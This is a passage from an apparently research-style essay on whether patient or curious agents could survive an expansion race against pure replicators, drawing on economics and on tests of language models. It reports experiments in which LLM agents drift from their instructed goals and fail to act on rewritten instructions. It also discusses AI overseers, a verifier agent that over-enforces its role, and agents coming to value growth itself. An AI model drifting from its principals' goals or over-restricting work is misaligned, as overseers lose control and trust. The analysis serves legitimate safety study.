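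*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) surveys models in which survival depends on accurate beliefs as well as patience. Traders live forever and can bet on any future event, and the economy's total income has a fixed ceiling. Each trader has a survival index, and any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses everything. The index is −d, where d is the trader's rate of time preference, minus a penalty for inaccurate beliefs. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler distance, a standard measure of how far the trader's probabilities are from the true ones.

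Suppose two traders bet on a fair coin once a year. Ann knows the coin is fair and has a time preference of 1 per cent. Ben has a time preference of only 0.1 per cent but thinks heads has a 55 per cent chance. His mistake lowers his index by 0.5 points, to about −0.6 per cent, while hers is −1 per cent, so Ben drives Ann out. If he thought heads had a 60 per cent chance, the mistake would lower his index by 2 points and Ann would drive him out instead. Exploration that improves an agent's forecasts can therefore make up for the resources it uses in these markets, and only exploration beyond that point puts the agent at a disadvantage.

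Curvature makes no difference in that example because total income can't grow past its ceiling. When Blume and Easley let the economy grow at a rate g, the index becomes −d − (n − 1)g minus the penalty for inaccurate beliefs. Take two traders with accurate beliefs in an economy that grows by 2 per cent a year. The first has no time preference and a curvature n of 2, which gives an index of −2 per cent. The second has a time preference of 1 per cent and an n of 1, which gives −1 per cent. The second trader ends up with everything because its index is higher, even though it discounts the future and the first trader doesn't.

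Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, likewise finds that survival depends on a combination of accurate beliefs, patience and relative risk aversion, which is the usual name for n in finance. Blume and Easley warn that the name is misleading here, because n would have the same effect in a world without risk. It matters because it determines how readily a trader will give up consumption at one date for more at another. Christiano's slogan therefore needs correcting, because selection in a growing economy favours whoever reinvests the most, and patience is only one reason to reinvest.

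Mistakes can be another reason. Blume and Easley give an example in which traders can't bet against one another's errors. Two equally patient traders buy an asset that doubles their money each round, but one believes it triples their money. Their n is one half, so they save more when they expect a higher return. The realist saves a quarter of her wealth each round and the optimist saves three-eighths. After ten rounds, the realist's share of their joint wealth has fallen from half to below 2 per cent. If their n were above 1, the optimist would save less than the realist.

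### Adding a pure replicator

Every household and trader in the models of Ramsey's conjecture and market selection values consumption and discounts the future at least slightly, so none of them is a pure replicator. The winner is the one that spends least, but it never stops spending.

Blume and Easley come closest to addressing whether patient agents can compete when they compare fixed rules of behaviour instead of preferences. They find that a trader who saves the largest fraction of wealth, and spreads the savings according to the true probabilities, eventually owns everything. A pure replicator saves all its wealth, so nobody can save a larger fraction. If it also judges probabilities correctly, a patient agent can at best tie with it, and only by reinvesting everything as well.

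In an economy like Becker's, a pure replicator would end up with the capital instead of the most patient household. That household stops accumulating when the return on capital falls to its own rate of time preference. The replicator would keep investing as long as extra capital produced anything at all, which would push the return lower still. The patient household would then run down its capital like everyone else and live on wages. If the replicator could also build workers, those wages might fall too.

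These results describe where an economy ends up if the process never stops, but give little information about how fast it gets there. An agent with a time preference of 0.1 per cent and an n of 1 loses everything to a pure replicator in the limit, but after a century it still has 90 per cent as much as the replicator. If a resource race ended soon enough, the agent would be left with nearly half of the total. The models also assume that people trade voluntarily and keep what they own. They include no unclaimed territory or theft, so although they can show that thrift wins in a market, they can't show that it would win a land grab.

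### Time preference in current language models

Researchers have recently started to measure time preference in language models, mostly by asking them to choose between money now and more money later. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one month to five years. It estimated how much delayed money each model treated as equal to $1,000 now, and excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve. The answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o fit a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly. Across the models tested, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale.

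A hyperbolic discounter values a reward after t days at 1/(1 + kt) of its full amount, where a higher k means more impatience. *Utility Engineering* treats the improving fit of this curve as a sign that larger models place considerable weight on the future. But the curve's shape doesn't show how patient a model is, since k can be large or small. The shape also makes deferral less reliable, because hyperbolic discounters change their minds. With k at 0.005, an agent would rather have $140 in 1,100 days than $100 in 1,000 days. After 1,000 days, it would rather take the $100 at once, even though it sincerely planned to wait.

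In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire of 27 such choices and found values of k below 0.005, against about 0.013 for people. By this measure the models were three to eight times more patient than humans, but still far less patient than the deferral argument requires. If k is 0.005 per day, the questionnaire's usual unit, a reward loses about two-thirds of its value in the first year.

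The answers may not reflect a stable preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also offered Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive before it, yet the model chose the larger one about half the time. Its choice depended on the order of the options and hardly at all on the size of the reward. The strongest commercial models they tested chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time, so the problem is partly a weakness of small models. But *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models tested, including several designed to reason at length, didn't respond to delays and rewards in the regular way discounting predicts. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that models' choices shift with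 the wording of the question, whereas a person's k stays fairly stable for a year.

The models may also be imitating people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a conversation in which a model was asked how it had reached its answer and replied that it had estimated a typical human discount rate and had no use for money itself. Such explanations are weak evidence of what happens inside a model, but imitation is plausible because the questions resemble well-known psychology experiments.

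All of these tests use imaginary money and delays of at most ten years. A model taking them gives up nothing by waiting and has no holdings to protect, so its answers are very weak evidence of how an agent with its own resources would behave over centuries. Developers may also be able to choose a model's time preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a signal to Qwen3-4B's internal activity that more than tripled the odds that it would favour the long-term option, and the opposite signal made it favour the short-term one.

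## Whether curiosity can be postponed

An agent can be perfectly patient and still want something that can't wait. Whether curiosity can wait depends on what an agent that values it actually wants. There are at least four possibilities:

- *A drive.* The agent investigates things whenever it thinks, because it finds investigating rewarding.
- *Total discovery.* It wants as many discoveries as possible over all of time.
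- *Constant novelty.* It wants something new in every period.
- *Exploration somewhere.* It wants exploring minds to exist and doesn't mind whose they are.

Deferral suits an agent that wants to discover as much as possible in total. This agent doesn't care whether a discovery comes in the first century or the millionth, so it can let its resources grow and spend them later. But waiting helps only if extra resources keep producing extra discoveries. If there were a finite list of things to find out, and 1 per cent of all resources were enough to finish it, an agent that spent early and was left with 1 per cent would discover as much as a patient agent with half.

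An agent that needs novelty in every period can't postpone curiosity, because later novelty won't make up for even one dull period. But if an agent cares only about the total across all periods, it loses just one part in a million by spending a thousand dull years before a billion interesting ones.

The agent could also spend a little on novelty throughout the race. Suppose it starts with 100 units, earns 3 per cent a year, and spends a fixed 1 unit a year instead of 1 per cent of its holdings. Its spending shrinks as a share of its wealth, and it always keeps at least two-thirds as much as a pure replicator, however long the race lasts. If it spends only 0.03 units a year, it keeps at least 99 per cent as much. This works for a single mind that needs little novelty. If every copy of the agent needs its own novelty, spending grows with the agent, which falls further behind the pure replicator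 each year.

An online essay on boredom argues that humans value a steady supply of new insights for its own sake, whatever boredom first evolved to do. One reader objected that many people are happy to succeed in the same way year after year, and want new things mainly for status.

Curiosity is hardest to postpone when it is a drive. An agent with only that drive has no reason to hold it back. To defer it, the agent must also want to be curious later, and that desire gives it a reason to wait.

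Bostrom distinguishes eudaemonic agents that lose their inclinations from those that only suppress them. A drive suppressed for the whole race is presumably still the same motive if the agent would act on it once the pressure lifted. Someone who has had no time for the piano in ten years, but would play tomorrow if they had the time, still loves playing. Similarly, a drive that takes over only when nothing more urgent needs attention could lie idle for the whole race without changing. If the agent deletes the drive and later rebuilds it from a description, the result looks more like a new motive with the same content. An agent that wants total discovery needn't care about the difference, but anyone who hoped that curious minds would survive the race, and not just reappear after it, has reason to.

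### Leaving exploration to others

Agents that want exploration to exist, no matter who does it, face the free-rider problem that Bostrom raised. For them, exploring minds are a public good, because everyone who wants such minds to exist benefits whether or not they helped pay. In Bostrom's example, a million people want there to be eudaemonic agents in the far future. Each person sees that one contribution will make almost no difference and spends the money on something else, so the eudaemonic agents disappear. All million people would have preferred a world in which everyone paid into a "eudaemonics conservation fund".

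Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives a numerical example of a similar problem and lists scientific inquiry and art as possible moral public goods. In its main example, a million people own a galaxy each. They can fill it with simulations of themselves or with something everybody values, and each person values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good. Acting alone, everyone chooses simulations. If they all agreed to fund the shared good instead, there would be a million galaxies' worth of it, which each person would value a thousand times as much as one galaxy of their own simulations. With fewer than a thousand people, the agreement wouldn't be worth making.

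Patience doesn't solve the problem of each civilisation leaving exploration to the others. Even if a thousand civilisations kept up with the replicators, preserved their goals perfectly and recognised the right time to stop saving, each could still devote all its resources to a private project.

Forethought was at first optimistic that voluntary contracts could fix this, but found the free-rider problem surprisingly hard to escape. Each person still does best by not switching to the shared good while everyone else does. People might even use advanced technology to stop valuing the shared good so they can avoid paying for it. A government could tax everyone, which would require the kind of authority that Bostrom thought necessary anyway. Agents would also have a reason to contribute if they treated their own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose, because keeping their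 money would then suggest that the others are keeping theirs. But not every agent will accept this way of making decisions.

The free-rider problem arises only if agents would rather use their resources for something other than exploration. An agent whose only terminal value is that exploration exists has no other goal to put its resources toward, so it gains nothing by leaving exploration to others.

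An agent that wants to do the exploring itself also avoids the problem, since nobody else's exploration will satisfy it. But if it only wants to know what is on a distant world, it can wait for someone else to survey the place and then copy the report, unless the surveyor keeps the report secret or charges for it.

### Learning that the race requires

Perhaps an agent doesn't need to postpone much of its curiosity, because every competitor has to learn and explore to keep competing. A questioner at Carlsmith's talk doubted that pure replicators would need much intelligence, suggesting that a superintelligence might release a mindless blight in each galaxy it reached. Carlsmith accepted that something like this could succeed in some conditions, but he thought the blight would eventually need to be clever too if it had to fight clever rivals or deal with new problems.

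In his interview with Forethought, Carlsmith described the rulers of such a world as godlike minds that would deeply understand the universe and have extraordinary technology, though they might not be conscious. The host added that a good space programme needs many specialised parts and the factories to make them, so the result would be complex even if it was grey and lifeless. Carlsmith agreed, but he took little comfort from a universe full of very detailed machines. In his talk, he acknowledged that competition might produce a changing variety of strategies, like an ecosystem, instead of one design repeated everywhere.

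Competition favors knowledge only where it helps agents compete. Carlsmith imagines a branch of mathematics in which false beliefs make an agent more powerful. Selection for general intelligence would tend to correct those beliefs, but strong enough selection for power might produce minds that are excellent at mathematics except in that branch. Replicators could therefore know an enormous amount and still have gaps in their knowledge that none of them had reason to fill.

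Millidge is more hopeful in his December 2025 talk. He points out that plankton compete intensely in an ocean that is mostly the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced all the others. He argues that an organism has limited energy and so can't be good at everything, and that each species creates openings for others. Also, when a species becomes very common, its rivals gain more by evolving ways to counter it.

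Millidge argues that human values came out of this kind of competition, so competing AI systems might develop similar ones. He counts play and curiosity among these values, notes that many animals share them, and treats them as simple drives that push a learner to try new things. His conditions for recognisable values include roughly equal power, gains from trade, and agents that remember how others have behaved. But these conditions mostly explain cooperation rather than curiosity, since an agent alone on a strange planet would still have reason to explore.

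Whether an agent needs to value curiosity depends mainly on whether its computing power is limited. Millidge regards values as rules of thumb for agents that can't work out the best action every time. An AI that could always do the calculation would still cooperate when that was useful, but it wouldn't need to value cooperation. The same is true of exploration, as the commenter on his talk argued.

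*Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* suggests how a rule of thumb could become a value. Seeking information is so useful in the long run that adaptive organisms may have come to value it independently of immediate reward, while boredom signals that it may be time to try something else. This hypothesis makes Millidge's account of animals more plausible, but it gives much less reason to expect the same in an AI that can calculate when exploring is worthwhile.

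The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's formal account of curiosity helps to distinguish exploring because it is useful from exploring for its own sake. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes a curious agent that stores its observations and looks for patterns that let it encode them in fewer bits, as the law of gravity does for observations of falling apples. The agent is rewarded in proportion to the bits it saves, so it enjoys making progress in learning. A dark room soon bores it because there is nothing left to learn, and random noise on a screen bores it because the noise is always new but has no pattern to find.

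Schmidhuber recommends building curiosity into agents because it is useful. Agents with limited computing power and few outside rewards would otherwise take a long time to discover that it helps. But once built in, the drive rewards learning whether or not the learning is useful.

Suppose an investigation uses c units of resources and is expected to return p units, and that a curious agent values the learning itself at v units. A pure replicator investigates if p is greater than c, while the curious agent investigates if p + v is greater than c. If c is 10 and p is 12, both investigate. If p is only 4 and v is 8, only the curious agent investigates, and it can expect to lose 6 units of resources. To defer its curiosity, it has to act as if v were zero until the competition is over. It therefore postpones only the investigations that are expected to return no more resources than they use.

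The number of investigations a patient agent has to postpone probably rises as the race goes on. The essay on boredom describes a paperclip maximiser that at first devotes a lot of resources to finding better methods, then fewer as improvements become harder to find, and eventually just repeats the best known method. A critic replied that efficient agents do get bored when most of the possibilities are still unexplored. These views are compatible. Early in the race, research helps agents compete, so even a pure replicator looks curious and a patient agent has little to postpone. Late in the race, hardly any research helps, so the patient agent has to postpone almost everything it would still like to investigate.

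### Things that don't keep

Some of what an agent postpones studying may be gone by the time it is ready. Carlsmith gives the example of a replicator that wastefully burns a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. A paperclip maximiser would regret the lost matter, but a curious agent may also care which matter the racers burn. The Sun contains more than 99.8 per cent of the solar system's mass. Racers who dismantled everything else for building material would use less than 0.2 per cent of the matter, but they would destroy all the planets' geology and any life there. A patient agent would then have to choose, like the gardeners in Carlsmith's interview, between destroying what it wanted to keep and falling behind.

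The agent could record things before destroying them. In Schmidhuber's account, the reward comes from finding patterns in data, so an agent can collect the data now and try to understand it later. He advises storing everything. He estimates that half the capacity of a human brain could hold a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits a second. Over three billion seconds, that is nearly 40 terabytes. Shulman thought a probe might carry many exabytes, each of which could hold about 27,000 such lifetimes.

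Agents may therefore have the resources to store records, but they can't let collecting them delay expansion. If probes advanced in hops of 10 light years and spent an extra hour observing at each stop, after 10 billion light years they would be more than 100,000 years behind probes that hadn't. Any survey has to run during construction without slowing it. Even then, later questions could be answered only if the instruments happened to collect the relevant data, and nobody can do a new experiment on an ecosystem that no longer exists.

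Other things disappear whether or not agents compete. Fossils erode and stars explode, so an agent that waits billions of years will miss some of them even if every competitor is careful.

The race also changes the order of discoveries, because competitors look for the useful ones first. An agent that wants to discover as much as possible in total loses nothing from this, because those discoveries count whenever it makes them. But an agent that wants to work out the laws of physics at leisure may have to do it in a hurry, because it needs a better engine to compete.

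### Arriving after science is complete

Suppose a patient agent ends the competition with half of all resources, but by then it knows every fundamental law and has every technology worth having. What could it still explore?

An agent that postponed curiosity until after the competition would still have plenty of mathematics to explore, because competition rewards only the mathematics that helps someone compete. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms that a computer could list settles every question in arithmetic. This doesn't guarantee that the remaining questions are interesting. But Schmidhuber notes that there is no general method for finding the shortest program that produces a given set of data. An agent therefore usually can't be sure that it has found the simplest explanation, even for things it thinks it understands. This gives it a reason to keep looking, though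 it may find nothing.

Art is even less likely to run out, because agents make it instead of finding it. Schmidhuber's curious agents create new patterns as well as discover existing ones. A pure replicator would have little reason to compose music unless the music helped it influence someone, so the race should leave most possible music unwritten.

An agent that understood its own mind completely might still tire of art. The essay on boredom describes a conscious chess machine that enjoys the variety of its games until it can watch its own program run and sees the same steps every time. The essay presents this as a nightmare, not a prediction. An agent can know roughly how its mind works without knowing each thought in advance, and if it can edit itself, it could choose not to be bored by its basic operations.

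Whether an agent can postpone its curiosity about history depends much more on how the race went. Even with complete knowledge of physics, it couldn't work out who had lived on a planet if a competitor had melted down the ruins. It needs surviving traces, and these are easy to destroy by accident. The race would also add a long history, though an agent that took part would already know some of it.

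There might also be billions of particular worlds that nobody had examined closely. The agent couldn't work out from general laws alone where the mountains are on any one of them. But after studying a million barren planets, it would probably find few new patterns in the next, though there would always be new facts to collect. Schmidhuber similarly notes that an observer who already has a good model of a typical face only has to store how a new face differs. An agent that wants general understanding might therefore run out of interesting planets long before one that wants to know each planet individually.

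The agent could instead create new minds that hadn't yet learned any science. In Schmidhuber's account, how interesting something is depends on what the observer already knows, so an old law could be as exciting to a newcomer as it was to its discoverer. This might fully satisfy an agent that wants exploring minds to exist. An agent that wants total discovery would have to decide whether finding the same law twice counts as two discoveries. If it counts as only one, the agent will have to use most of its resources to learn things that competition didn't already force it to learn.

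## Whether the goal survives until it can be acted on

An agent that postpones its curiosity must still be curious when the time comes to act on it. By then, the agent in charge may be the thousandth or the millionth successor of the one that decided to wait. The goal could disappear along the way for any of five reasons:

- *Copying errors.* A fault in storage or transmission damages the record of the goal.
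- *Learning and self-improvement.* The record stays intact, but the agent comes to read it differently or stops acting on it.
- *Combination.* Modules or agents that work properly on their own pursue something else once they join together.
- *Delegation.* The agent hands its resources to a successor with other goals.
- *Growth as an end.* After pursuing growth as a means for so long, the agent comes to value it for itself.

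### Copying errors

Living things evolve partly because they copy their genes imperfectly. Shulman argued that computers can resist this kind of change far better than animals, because they can store the same information several times, compare the copies and correct any that differ.

A simple method is to compare the copies and keep the majority value for each bit. Suppose a probe carries a goal one gigabyte long, or 8 billion bits, and each bit has a one in a million chance of flipping between one check and the next. A single copy would have about 8,000 wrong bits by the first check. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if the same bit flips in at least two of them, and adding more copies makes a wrong majority much less likely.

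| Copies | Chance of even one wrong bit after a check |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 1 in 12.5 million |
| 7 | 1 in 3.6 trillion |
| 9 | about 1 in 10^18 |

A probe with nine copies could run a billion checks and still have only a one in a billion chance of getting a single bit wrong. Nine gigabytes is little compared with the exabytes of other data on board, and real error-correcting codes need less space than whole copies. But the calculation assumes that faults affect each copy independently. If a software bug rewrote all nine in the same way, a majority vote among them would not correct the error.

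Bostrom also expects error-correcting codes to make copying errors negligible, and suggests that uploads could verify each copy several times before running it. He suggests encrypting a replicator's control system too, so that almost any random change would destroy the replicator. This could be especially useful to a patient agent, because a probe instructed to expand and then explore would become a working pure replicator if a fault erased the second instruction. If the probe needed an intact copy of the goal to decrypt its engine software, the same fault would disable it.

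### Changes that leave the record intact

Error correction would solve most of the problem if an agent could keep its goal in a separate file, and learn and improve without changing how it reads that file. But it may not be possible to separate a goal from the rest of a mind in this way. Suppose the file tells the agent to study living things. After a million years of engineering, the agent may have built factories that repair themselves, reproduce and adapt, and it has to decide whether these count as living. If it concludes that they are the most interesting living things around, it could finish competing with the file unchanged and then use all the resources it has gained to build more factories.

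Bostrom doubts that even an advanced civilisation could predict all the effects of growth, learning and enhancement. A new mental ability might interact with old ones in ways nobody foresaw. An individual might become a fitness-maximiser while maturing or after encountering new ideas, despite showing no sign of this at first. He thinks preventing this entirely might require a static society that bans individual experimentation and enhancement and never reorganises itself.

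A static society would be a bad place to pursue curiosity. It would probably also lose the race, since its rivals would keep improving their engines. An agent could try to freeze only its values by continuing with science but forbidding itself any reasoning that might change those values. It would then have to give up much of philosophy. New technology often raises philosophical questions, including how to use it safely, so the ban might slow down engineering as well.

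An agent could arrange to undo changes instead of preventing them. Bostrom suggests "safety pacts", in which an agent gives others it trusts the power to reverse its self-modifications. They would use this power if they believed a modification had changed the agent in a way it wouldn't have approved of beforehand. An upload could appoint a copy of itself as overseer and give the copy a set period in which to reverse the change.

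Such a pact works better against sudden changes than gradual ones. Suppose each upgrade alters a thousandth of what the agent values, and the overseer is a copy from just before the upgrade that overlooks any change smaller than a hundredth. The overseer approves every upgrade, yet after a thousand of them only 37 per cent of the original values remain. A copy of the very first version would notice the change after about ten upgrades. But if it remained the overseer, it would eventually have to judge a mind a thousand upgrades ahead of its own.

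Overseers also use computing power, and each probe would have to carry its own overseers because it couldn't wait for a verdict from home. They would have to inspect a patient agent's motives directly, because its behaviour looks the same as a pure replicator's until the race ends.

### Combining and delegating

In Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, some uploads hire an executive module to scan their goals and manage their assets. He expects modules that follow a common standard to be more productive because they work together more easily, which creates pressure to use them. A curious civilisation might therefore end up with standard modules for navigation, mining and defence, and only its executive module would contain the goal of satisfying curiosity. If the other modules carried out their own tasks too single-mindedly, the civilisation could stop pursuing that goal even though nobody had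 removed it.

Teams of AI agents already have a mild version of this problem. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent may put its own role ahead of the team's overall task. For example, a verifier may be too strict about accepting only answers beyond doubt. Each of its actions may look reasonable, but the team wastes resources on steps that contribute little to the task.

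When agents delegate to successors, small changes in values add up over generations. Bostrom points out that eudaemonic values can last if the original agents neither die nor change their preferences, or if they reproduce almost exclusively in ways that pass those preferences on undiluted. Otherwise, at least as many agents must acquire the values as lose them. Suppose one in 1,000 curious lineages loses its curiosity each generation, and one in 3,000 of the other lineages gains it. If neither kind grows faster, the curious share settles at a quarter, whatever its starting value. If no lineage gains curiosity, the curious share halves about every 700 generations.

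Uploads could pass their goals to successors less often, since they don't age and can keep backups in different places. But a civilisation that colonises space with self-copying probes creates new successors at every stop.

### Growth for its own sake

A patient agent pursues growth throughout the race so that it can do something else later, but it might come to want growth for its own sake. People who have saved for decades sometimes find it hard to start spending. Carlsmith suggests that valuing instrumental goods for themselves may be a competitive advantage. If so, selection would push every competitor towards becoming a locust, including those that started with other goals.

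The size of this advantage depends on how well the agent plans. A perfect planner gains nothing by valuing growth for its own sake, because it already takes every step that growth requires. An agent with limited computing power has to keep working out why growth serves its purpose. An agent that wants growth for its own sake can skip that work, and it isn't tempted to spend its resources early. Carlsmith mentions that agents may also save resources if they don't care what their successors value, because they don't need to prevent drift.

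Learning also helps an agent compete, so the agent might come to value learning for itself, as animals may have done. Drift could thus create curiosity as well as destroy it. But selection would favor an agent that overvalues growth over one that overvalues learning, because the first does more of what competition rewards, while the second sometimes investigates when doing so makes it less competitive.

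### How fast a variant takes over

Suppose that one patient lineage in a million turns into a pure replicator at the start of the race. From then on, it grows faster than the others by a fraction s per generation. After n generations, the ratio of pure replicators to patient agents is:

10^(−6) × e^(sn)

If s is 0.1 per cent, this ratio is about 0.02 after 10,000 generations, so pure replicators still hold about 2 per cent of the total. After 20,000 generations, they outnumber patient agents by 485 to 1. If s is zero, the ratio stays at one in a million however long the competition lasts.

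The next table gives the number of generations before pure replicators draw level.

| Lineages that turn at the start | Advantage of 0.1% | Advantage of 0.01% | Advantage of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 13,800 | 138,000 | 1.4 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 27,600 | 276,000 | 2.8 million |

Making the original change a million times rarer only doubles the time that patient agents have, while making the advantage ten times smaller gives them ten times as long. The number of generations and the size of the advantage therefore matter more than the error rate, unless the rate is so low that probably no lineage changes. If a million lineages each make one copy per generation for 20,000 generations, they make 20 billion copies. With one fault per 10^18 copies, the chance that any of them goes wrong is about one in 50 million. Error correction might achieve that rate for stored data,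 but nobody has a comparable method for changes that come from learning.

Protecting the goal can backfire if the protection slows growth. Suppose one unguarded lineage in 10,000 loses its goal each generation, and gains no advantage by losing it. A guard reduces this to one in a billion but slows growth by 0.1 per cent per generation. Any lineage that loses the goal also drops the guard, so it grows faster than the lineages still guarded.

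| Generations | Share that keeps the goal without a guard | Share that keeps the goal with a guard |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 37% | 98% |
| 20,000 | 14% | 0.2% |

The guard works very well for the first 10,000 generations but has failed almost completely by 20,000. If the guarded agents also face outside rivals that never had a guard, they fall behind from the start, because the slowdown compounds like any other lasting handicap.

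A civilisation has some control over the number of generations. Probes that copied themselves every 10 light years would need a billion generations to travel 10 billion light years, but probes that hopped a million light years at a time, from galaxy to galaxy, would need only 10,000. Longer hops could therefore do more to preserve the goal than better copying, if the probes could manage them.

The formula also assumes that every lineage competes for the same resources, so that any advantage compounds. Bostrom notes that a population can grow exponentially, but the resources within its reach can't, even if it expands in all directions at the speed of light. In space, expanding faster may therefore matter more than reproducing faster.

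Suppose each galaxy goes to whoever arrives first, and one lineage turns into a pure replicator that travels 0.1 per cent faster than the rest. If the change happens when the frontier is 10 million light years from home, the lineage is first to reach about half of the galaxies 10 billion light years away. If it happens when the frontier is a billion light years out, that share falls to about 0.4 per cent. A colonising civilisation would therefore do best to guard its goal most carefully at the beginning, when a single defector could do the most damage.

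### A goal that never gets used

A patient agent's goal doesn't visibly affect its behaviour during the race, which might make the goal easier to lose. Fish that live in dark caves often lose their eyes over many generations, because a mutation that damages the eyes does no harm in the dark and may even save some energy. Curiosity could disappear in the same way, because losing it would not make an agent less competitive.

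This comparison works less well for stored data, because a computer can check an unused file against a reference copy as reliably as a used one, which a fish can't do with its eyes. A goal may even be safest in an archive that nobody edits. The danger is greater if the goal exists only as a pattern in a neural network, because further training on other tasks can overwrite it.

An agent that asks before every decision what will lead to the most exploration in the end is still using its goal, even if the answer is always to build more probes. It could save effort by deciding once to grow and never asking again. But it would then behave as if growth were its only goal, and might have trouble remembering that it had another.

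*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two failures in language-model agents that work on long tasks. In "commitment drift", the agent's intention no longer appears in the text it is working from. In "binding drift", the intention and the things it concerns are both there, but the agent loses the connection between them. A patient civilisation would have the first problem if nobody passed the goal on to a new probe. It would have the second if the probe could recite its goal but didn't recognise the planet in front of it as something it was supposed to explore.

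The agent could protect itself against both problems by occasionally exploring a little, as if the competition were over. Such rehearsal is a form of early consumption, so the losses compound. An agent that used a millionth of its holdings for this each year would be only 0.1 per cent behind its rivals after a thousand years, but 63 per cent behind after a million. In a very long competition, it would have to rehearse less often or on a smaller scale.

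### Tests on language-model agents

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents return to their original goal after pursuing something else. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its original objective over time. They were looking partly for early signs of "intrinsification", in which a system comes to pursue money or power as an end in itself after first seeking it only as a means.

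In one experiment, four language models from 2024 each managed a simulated investment fund. Each agent's main goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. But its instructions were to maximise profit first and ignore emissions until the fund reached $5 billion, when it would qualify for large environmental investments. After that, the agent was to put its whole budget into low-emission companies and sell its high-emission stocks. Nobody told the agent when the fund had reached the threshold, so it had to keep checking.

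The profit phase lasted from 2 to 64 simulated quarters. The researchers made sure each agent finished it with more than 95 per cent of its portfolio in stocks chosen for profit, then watched the agent for another ten quarters. They ran 20 trials at each length. For comparison, they also ran agents that minimised emissions from the start. They gave each tested agent two drift scores between 0 and 1. One measured how much less of its budget the agent put into low-emission companies than the comparison agent did. The other measured how much more of its final portfolio was still in high-emission stocks.

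All the agents drifted more after longer profit phases, but some drifted far more than others. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly bought the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of its 240 runs, even when the researchers added emails and news articles that favoured profit. It failed to sell a small share of its old stocks, but only in the hardest conditions.

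Sonnet's record is encouraging, but even 240 fully independent runs couldn't rule out a failure rate as high as 1.2 per cent, and these weren't fully independent because all 20 runs at each length started from the same profit phase. At that failure rate, a goal would have only about a 30 per cent chance of surviving a hundred such phases.

Arike and colleagues also investigated why the agents drifted. When they replaced the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated a single piece of text, most of the drift disappeared, so the agents' distance from their original instructions wasn't the main cause. But when they replaced the agents' earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of these replies. This suggests that the agents were copying their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant. If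 it is right, a long period of pursuing something else weakens an agent's commitment to a goal more than simply not acting on the goal does.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with several models from 2025 and swapped the two goals. The agents minimised emissions for 16 or 32 quarters and then had to maximise profit. The newer models consistently recognised when to switch, and most of them showed little drift afterwards, but in the 32-quarter version Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the right goal without fully acting on it.

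The newer models did worse when they took over from a weaker one. In this version, GPT-4o mini ran the fund for the first phase and the next ten quarters, and then a newer model inherited it with the full record of GPT-4o mini's actions. When the first phase lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within ten quarters. Most of the others spent each new quarter's budget on profitable stocks but kept the environmental stocks they had inherited.

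This kind of failure would be disastrous for a patient agent. By the end of the race, it has accumulated nearly everything it will ever own and may have little new income. If it used only that income for its original goal, almost nothing would go to exploration.

Menon and colleagues also let agents maximise profit for 15 quarters and then rewrote their instructions, making emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting usually switched. An agent can therefore have its goal intact in its instructions and still repeat its past behaviour.

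An agent's stated goal is useful but incomplete evidence of what it will do. Arike and colleagues asked their agents to state their goals at the end and found that the answers generally matched how far the agents had drifted. But some of the newer models in the later tests named the right goal and still left their old investments in place. A rehearsal would therefore have to check how a patient agent uses its resources as well as what it says it would do.

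None of these tests comes close to a long race. The agents received their goals as written instructions, which stayed available throughout, and the researchers didn't retrain the models during the tests. So the results can't show what would happen to a goal while an agent's own mind was changing. They also come from models that are now one or two generations old, and newer models may do better.

The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to change how they ordered a queue of patients, more of the models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues suspect this was because the task was simpler. Clearer instructions also helped some models. In one version of the investment test, GPT-5-mini returned fully to its goal only when explicitly told to use the stocks it already held as well as its new budget. A patient agent should probably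 be just as explicit in telling its successors what to do with everything they inherit.

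## How the expansion race closes and how much it burns

A patient agent could copy its rivals' behaviour perfectly, keep its goal intact and still end up with nothing if the race never ends or destroys everything worth having. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models a race to colonise other star systems in which both dangers are serious. Shulman wrote his defence of deferral partly in reply to it.

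### How Hanson's model works

In the model, space is almost empty apart from scattered oases, such as stars, where colonists can find resources. A seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which later turns what it has built into new seeds and launches them towards oases further out. Many seeds break down or hit dust on the way. The colonists choose how long to grow before launching, how many seeds to send, how fast and how far the seeds fly, and how sturdy to make them.

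The race depends on a lineage's average speed, which is the length of a hop divided by the time spent growing and flying. This invented example assumes that seeds fly at half the speed of light and that only one in ten survives each 5 light years. A new colony needs 40 years before it can launch a single seed, and after that the number it can launch grows tenfold every 20 years. By the time it can launch 10,000, it has used up the best material, and growth slows to tenfold every century. Each colony waits until it has enough seeds for one to survive the trip on average.

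| Length of hop | Seeds needed | Years growing | Years in flight | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
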